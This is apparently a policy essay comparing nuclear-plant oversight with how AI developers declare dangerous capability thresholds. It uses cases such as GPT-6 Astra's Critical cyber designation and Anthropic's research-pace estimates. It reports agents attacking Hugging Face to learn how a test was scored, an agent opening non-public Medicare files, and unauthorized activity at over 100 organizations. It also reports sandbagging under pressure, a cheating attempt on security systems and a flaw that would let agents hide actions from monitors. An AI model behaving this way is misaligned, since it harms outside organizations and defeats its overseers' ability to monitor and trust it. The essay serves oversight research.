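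A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Someone with better tools or more patience might get more, so OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. When OpenAI could not rule out a crossing, it treated the model as having crossed, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The crew with a single fire alarm follows a similar rule when it cannot find out whether there is a fire.

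A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found signs that Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Neither result shows that Astra underperformed on its own initiative, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Because sandbagging can only hide a capability, it casts doubt on a finding that a model has not reached the top threshold, but not on a finding that it has.

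### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI made its first Critical designation in 2026, for Astra's cybersecurity capability. It did so just under four weeks after its first warning and began the release two days later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
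| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities |

After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI reached its conclusion and announced it the next morning, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was still in development, and the company's framework promises publication only for major deployments, so OpenAI told the public earlier than its own rules required.

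A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also escaped a hardened browser's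 protections and ran commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is good evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can attack "many" critical systems, because the published examples cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and declaring a level that is too high is safer than declaring one that is too low. But unlike declaring a nuclear emergency, declaring the higher level also has a commercial benefit, because it signals to customers how capable the product is.

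### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

For Critical models, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

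OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems in July of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some Astra training continued in August because it met the new security requirements, but many other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

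In OpenAI's defence, the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate standards. OpenAI can argue that it did so in August, when it required stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. It also applied these requirements while the crossing was only a possibility.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in advance what would count as adequate. OpenAI wrote the requirements, decided that it had met them and restarted the large training run, all within about three weeks of its first warning. A nuclear licensee at least has its chart before the emergency begins. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before they continue a frontier training run. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To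 Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the existing Preparedness Framework dates to 2023.

OpenAI also produced most of the evidence that its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, which were about one in twelve in these tests. In another test, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

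### What outsiders checked in Astra

In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. In its September announcement, the company named no outside body that had confirmed the Critical designation.

An outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Astra in simulated networks, where the model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and planted malware in software that other people would install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a version without OpenAI's cyber filters completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These results make the Critical designation more plausible, but they mainly measure whether Astra would attack targets it wasn't asked to attack. The institute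 published them on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

The results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra never took the tempting shortcut. Both can be true, because the tests differed and a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. The difference shows why a developer's own tests should not be the only evidence.

Forkast reports that two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, also publicly expressed deep concern that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had disclosed this decline in its release summary.

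The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. It objects that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", so outsiders cannot compare it with another company's threshold. The institute wants a public registry of models that have crossed important thresholds, with the tests behind each classification. A registry would help with comparison, but the classifications would still reflect the developer's judgement unless someone else repeated the tests.

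### Claude Opus 5.5

A developer can also declare that a model has not crossed a threshold, and the most important findings in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 are of this kind. The model had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the next one, CB-2. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research that it could attribute to AI.

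The CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons. Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, because the model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time. CB-2 covers new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires one that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

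Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, which makes it easier to apply consistently, but it also looks harder to meet. A model that could greatly help a competent team but couldn't replace a world-class expert might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The change came before the Opus 5.5 determination, so an outsider comparing results for different models needs to check which wording applied to each.

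The finding about research pace depends on an estimate that is hard to check, because the records that could settle it are inside the company. Suppose a company's research moves 2.4 times as fast as before, and the company estimates that extra staff and computing power alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast. If the effects multiply, AI's contribution is 2.4 divided by 1.5, or 1.6, which is short of a doubling. If the right figure for staff and computing power is 1.2, AI's contribution is exactly 2.

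A test also stops helping to show that a model is below a threshold once every new model gets nearly full marks. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. Earlier in the year, the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's classification of that model but thought the process was breaking down and would not reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

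Developers also use comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, relies partly on the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work and is usually sensible, but a mistake about the earlier model would carry over to the later one.

The CB-2 finding was Anthropic's own judgement. To repeat it, an outsider would have needed a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and specialists who are allowed to discuss weapons. Public users have neither, so they can challenge the reasoning in the card but cannot easily find a capability that Anthropic's testers missed.

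### The Medicare files

Developers also have to decide when to report that a model has done something wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The government therefore heard between 72 and 101 days after the event, depending on the day in June. Part of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the event. In its August account of its safeguards, the company says it had not been monitoring all training runs and other uses of its models with tools. It has since widened the monitoring and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can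 establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Faster alerts would not have shortened the rest of the delay, the ten to forty days between the discovery in August and 10 September. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had opened, but it could have told the government that something had happened and sent the details later, as nuclear licensees do.

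The case was one of many. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since the Hugging Face incident and has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The number shows that the review was thorough and that many organizations had not noticed, or had not traced, the activity on their own systems.

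### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess dangerous capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with these rules.

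| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Duty to report a threshold crossing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate notice; risk assessments accompany a new model | $1 million for each violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No separate notice | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
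| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Notice within two weeks when training passes a set amount of computing; a report to regulators on release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws deal mainly with incidents. None contains a simple duty to tell a regulator within a set number of days that a model has become capable of something dangerous. SB 53 comes closest for unreleased models. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August, four weeks before release, was therefore voluntary.

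The EU's notice does concern a threshold, which is 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into hardened browsers. Every recent frontier model has almost certainly passed it.

Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that opens files on a government portal probably meets none of these conditions. If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met it only if it discovered the event on or after 26 August. A 72-hour limit from discovery would have expired by 3 September at the latest. Reports under SB 53 go to California, so a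 foreign government whose files an agent has opened still depends on the company to tell it.

Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff establish whether an event is a safety incident, grade its severity, investigate it and then work out whether any law requires a report. This order is reasonable, but a deadline that runs from discovery can be very easy to push back if the company also decides when it has discovered something. The NRC deals with a similar problem in faulty preparations at nuclear plants by asking when the licensee should have known about the fault.

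The American penalties are small. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue even for the smallest. The EU's maximum for a company with €500 million in annual revenue would be €15 million.

### Pledges and proposals since September

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could see test results before the company chose a classification, which readers of a system card cannot do. The value of seeing results early depends on whether evaluators may publish a disagreement and on who can end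 their access.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

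On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, reported the results of their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this. The pilot took place earlier in 2026, so it is better evidence of what outside access can achieve than of whether the companies have kept their September pledges. The reviewers also examined only the safeguards around the models, not whether OpenAI had classified the models correctly.

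OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes the proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

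OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and if a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions, then

$$
\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)
$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

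A developer can calculate the measure throughout training, long before anyone could run an expert test of cyberattacks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of $-\ln p_i$ is 260 for both. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, their perplexities are $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and $e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5. Companies would need a common unit, such as prediction error per character, to use the same threshold.

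Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at writing attacks while its perplexity stayed the same, so the proposal needs the other tests. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a common measure, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels and what part governments would play.

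## Which nuclear checks would work for AI developers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and METR, an outside evaluator, came close to disagreeing over whether AI had crossed the threshold of doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

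METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In a system card dated the day before, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's overall rate of progress. METR's review may not have changed the decision, since Anthropic had already warned in a filing of 2 November that it might be close to the threshold (Playtech, *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind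 inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, 2026).

Investors therefore got formal notice of the crossing, while no AI law gave Anthropic a deadline for telling a safety regulator.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

A resident inspector is useful because the law guarantees them access to the plant and they can report a disagreement to the NRC without asking the licensee. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

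The closest AI equivalent began in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. METR had far less access during its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, in which METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found.

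A company can pay for its own inspection without compromising it. The NRC bills licensees for its inspectors' hours, but a licensee can't choose its inspectors or get rid of them by refusing to pay. AI developers, by contrast, choose their evaluators. METR took no money for its study of Anthropic's research pace but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

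Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is in a more awkward position because Anthropic will pay for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but a business partner still has a reason to stay on good terms. A levy on all large developers would copy the better feature of the nuclear arrangement if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them with the money.

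METR's embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. These limits probably matter little for judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but they matter more for finding out whether a customer has already tried to use it that way.

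Team size may be a bigger limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A nuclear plant has only two resident inspectors, but its equipment changes slowly and NRC specialists support them. Six evaluators could still do useful work if they examined selected determinations closely instead of trying to read everything.

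Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, which determines whether they can report without its consent. At the lowest level, they need approval to publish. At the upper two, which include METR's, Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions. Evaluators can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

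An assessor with the right to publish may still be unable to show readers much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is separate from the embedded team's work, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

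That is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a government agency in confidence. A resident inspector can usually report secret information without making it public, because the NRC can receive it and act on it. METR, by contrast, can only address the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If evaluators had a standing right to send their unredacted reports to a designated agency, Congress wouldn't need to issue a subpoena each time.

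The NRC's rotation of inspectors would be harder to copy. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant and sends residents to inspect other sites. AI companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR's embedded team doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions protect secrets, but an evaluator who knows only one company can't easily tell whether its standards are lax. Evaluators could make some comparisons if they served a fixed term at one company and waited before moving to the next. Government employees could move between companies more easily, since they don't sell their services to them.

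### What a data feed could carry

ERDS, the nuclear data feed, sends readings that the plant already collects. AI developers also collect plenty of relevant data. For its study of research pace, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of the computing power used to train models, and spending on AI agents over time.

| Record | What a government could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
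| Training compute | Whether a company has begun an unusually large training run | Progress from better methods |
| Test scores for internal models | Whether capability has jumped before a release | Abilities that the tests don't cover or the model conceals |
| Agent activity logs | Whether agents have attacked outside systems or carried out research alone | Activity that the company did not log |

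Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but a government that watched only compute would have missed the acceleration in Anthropic's case. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Scores for released models alone would have understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

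A data feed that starts only after a declaration can't catch a missing declaration. Suppose an AI company tests a model and wrongly concludes that it is below a threshold. If the company only has to send data after declaring a crossing, the government receives nothing at first and may never receive anything. At a nuclear plant, an automatic shutdown or a radiation reading could still alert the NRC, but an AI model can gain a dangerous ability without any change that an outsider can observe.

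The duty would therefore have to begin with the training run. The company could test new versions of the model on a schedule fixed in advance and send the scores each time. Weekly reports would probably be enough, rather than one every fifteen seconds, because capabilities don't change that quickly. Scores would also be less dangerous to store than test transcripts, which might contain instructions for making a weapon.

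Agent logs are too large and too sensitive to send in full. The company could keep them and send the government a cryptographic hash of each day's file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. Investigators could then check that the logs they received months later were the originals. A hash can't show that the logs were complete to begin with, so someone would still need to compare them with other records, such as the company's computing bills.

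### Reviewing a determination afterwards

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best example of outside review after an event. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how their test was scored. The investigators could establish this because OpenAI had kept records and gave them access.

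According to Reuters, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

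They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An NRC inspector doesn't have this worry, because a licensee can't refuse the inspection. The admission is a strong reason for a law that would let investigators in without an invitation, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

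METR published a proposal in July 2026 on the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might need and how investigators should share their findings. It deals with agents that act against people's intentions, so a review of threshold determinations would need different records, including draft assessments, dissenting opinions and the test results available on the day of the decision. The company would also have to keep these records when it decides a model is below a threshold, because those are the cases where it is most likely to have missed a crossing.

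Reviewers could also ask when the company should have known about a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is, describes Anthropic's disclosure that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous activity. A reviewer would ask whether an ordinary check in the second or third month would have found the gap. If so, the company would be responsible from then on.

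The same question applies to Anthropic's research threshold. In August the company had a private estimate just under two and had written that a higher figure was plausible. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticized the February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR itself said only that a crossing was plausible, so a penalty would be hard to justify, even though a strict reviewer might say that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed in August.

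The NRC does not apply this test to a crew's choice of emergency class, so using it for AI determinations would extend the nuclear rule. The extension is probably fair, because a company that spends weeks on an assessment is more like an auditor than a shift manager who must decide quickly.

### Rehearsed determinations

Nuclear drills can be scored because the person who writes the scenario knows which emergency class is right. AI developers rarely have a known answer to compare with their determinations, so a drill would have to supply one.

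Outside experts could test whether a developer's staff can find a hidden capability. They would train a small model to have a particular skill and to hide it unless the user enters a password, then give the model to the developer's testers without the password. The testers would try to find out what it could do. The experts could also test whether the company's safety committee draws the right conclusion from evidence it already has. They would write a file of invented test results, staff opinions and expert reports for the committee to classify.

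Something similar already exists for monitoring. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

A score from such drills would be imprecise. If a committee classified 18 of 20 cases correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 70% to 97%. Twenty cases would still be enough to identify a committee that was wrong half the time.

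The NRC's critique rule would work well for AI developers. A company would not be penalized for admitting an error in a drill, but would be penalized for grading a wrong answer as right. The drills would show little about whether a committee would be willing to delay a valuable product, because no real release would be at stake.

### What the incentives look like

In the earlier model, a company that knows it should declare does so if $C < qS + H$, where $C$ is the cost of declaring, $q$ the chance of discovery, $S$ the loss on discovery and $H$ the company's own expected loss from delay. The starting values for a plant were $C = 2$, $S = 10$ and $H = 0.5$.

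$C$ could be much larger for an AI developer, because a crossing can delay its main product or require expensive safeguards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose the delay itself, so the case shows only how much lost time matters in this industry.

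Suppose $C$ is 20 and nothing else changes. Silence then costs at most 10.5, even if discovery is certain, so the company says nothing. The loss that would make it indifferent is

$$
S = \frac{C - H}{q}
$$

| Chance of discovery | Loss needed when C is 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 390 |
| 15% | 130 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 90% | About 22 |

These values are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. When outsiders can't see much, only an enormous penalty works. Raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% cuts the necessary loss to a tenth, and doing that with evaluators and stored records is probably easier than getting a legislature to pass a fine ten times as large.

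$H$ may also be smaller for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant licensee. A licensee that hides an accident could lose its reactor. An AI developer whose model helps a stranger build a weapon might suffer little direct damage, although it would have more to lose if the model attacked the developer's own systems.

On this reasoning, California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small. If declaring a crossing would cost a company $100 million, the fine would offset only 1% of that, even if discovery were certain. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to $S$, but a fine linked to revenue would grow with the value of the product.

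Penalties work badly when the company is unsure. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and a 50% chance that someone would discover an unreported crossing, the loss needed to deter it from keeping quiet rises from 39 to 79. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed the threshold when it can't rule this out. That rule is more useful in this case, provided someone else can check whether the company really has ruled it out.

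Another approach is to reduce what a company loses by declaring. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. He compares the waiting period to a control rod that keeps the process from speeding out of control. The waiting period might also improve classification, although he does not make that argument. If every new frontier model has to wait, a company loses less time by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. If this reduced $C$ from 20 to 5, the necessary loss at a 50% chance of discovery would fall to 9. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the waiting period would cover research and not sales.

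A law could also protect companies that declare early by not penalizing honest over-classification, and it could reduce the penalty for late corrections that companies volunteer. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company that faces a penalty of 200 and a 10% chance of being caught would report itself if the penalty for doing so were no more than 20. The law shouldn't reward every declaration, though, because a company can use a high classification to advertise a model.

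Employees also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

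Fear of this kind lowers $q$, each witness's chance of reporting, whoever is right about the dismissals. In the earlier example of 20 independent witnesses, cutting $q$ from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the chance of at least one report from 33% to about 10%. A rule like 10 CFR 50.7 would help, but it would have to cover conversations with approved evaluators as well as reports to a government.

### Who should decide

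A nuclear licensee classifies its own emergency partly because nobody else could do so in time. That reason mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, because crossing a threshold seldom requires action within minutes. OpenAI took almost four weeks to move from its first warning about Astra to a designation. But if an agent has just broken into someone else's system, the developer has to stop it without waiting for anyone.

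The developer would still have to make the first determination, because it has the model, the records and most of the experts. But there is time for someone else to review the decision before a release. For the most dangerous thresholds, a model could be treated as over the threshold if either the developer or an appointed reviewer found that it was. The developer could then classify a model as over the threshold without the reviewer's agreement, even mistakenly, but would need that agreement to classify it as below.

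This would give an AI reviewer more authority over classification than the NRC normally uses. A cautious reviewer might also delay a release needlessly, since it has little to lose by holding up someone else's product. The company should therefore have a quick appeal, and the reviewer should have to cite evidence that a threshold was crossed. In Anthropic's case, METR's finding that a crossing was "plausible" might have justified treating the July models as above an early-warning threshold, but probably not stopping their release.

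### Objections to the comparison

Oversight like the NRC's could be less expensive for AI, because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), citing GAO, puts the NRC's headcount at 2,477 in June 2026, down from 2,957 two years earlier. Twenty evaluators at each of five AI developers would total 100 people, or about 4% of the NRC's staff. They would need technical support, and the companies would compete to hire them, so expertise may be harder to find than money.

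A more serious problem is that no AI regulator has the NRC's powers to refuse a licence, enter a plant and issue orders. Evaluators at AI companies rely on contracts and publicity. Some checks, including drills, record-keeping and embedded teams, could begin under contract, but only at companies that agree to them.

Creating a regulator would bring its own problems. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in the article on Amodei's proposals that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials who would control AI development honest. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. The NRC's recent history gives some support to his first point. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that President Trump fired a commissioner who had defended the agency's independence, and that a government lawyer told people at a meeting to assume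 the NRC would do "whatever we tell" it. But most of the stakeholders and NRC officials who spoke to GAO weren't worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety. If an AI regulator came under political pressure, evaluators who could publish without its permission would offer some protection.

Secrecy is a fair objection to giving many people wide access. Every evaluator with a company laptop is another target for spies and thieves, and details of how a model performs dangerous tasks can be dangerous too. A small cleared team and a feed of scores would limit the risk but not remove it, so the companies have a legitimate reason to negotiate over access as well as a self-interested one.

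The strongest objection is that AI thresholds are much harder to measure than water levels. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was that test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The threshold of 2 falls inside the confidence interval, so honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

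The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which criticized many tests for secret misbehaviour by models because they lacked hypotheses and control conditions. That criticism concerns tests of behaviour more than tests of capabilities, but a disputed test of either is a poor basis for a penalty.

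Writing thresholds more like emergency action levels would solve part of the problem. A company could list in advance the observations that would count as crossing a threshold, such as a model completing a specified research project without help. Some nuclear thresholds also depend on forecasts, and the NRC can still review whether the crew had good reasons for its forecast.

The company would also have to keep the list unchanged once testing began. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. A regulator could require notice of every change and apply the old wording to any model already in training. Reviewers could then at least judge the company against a standard it couldn't adjust after seeing the results.
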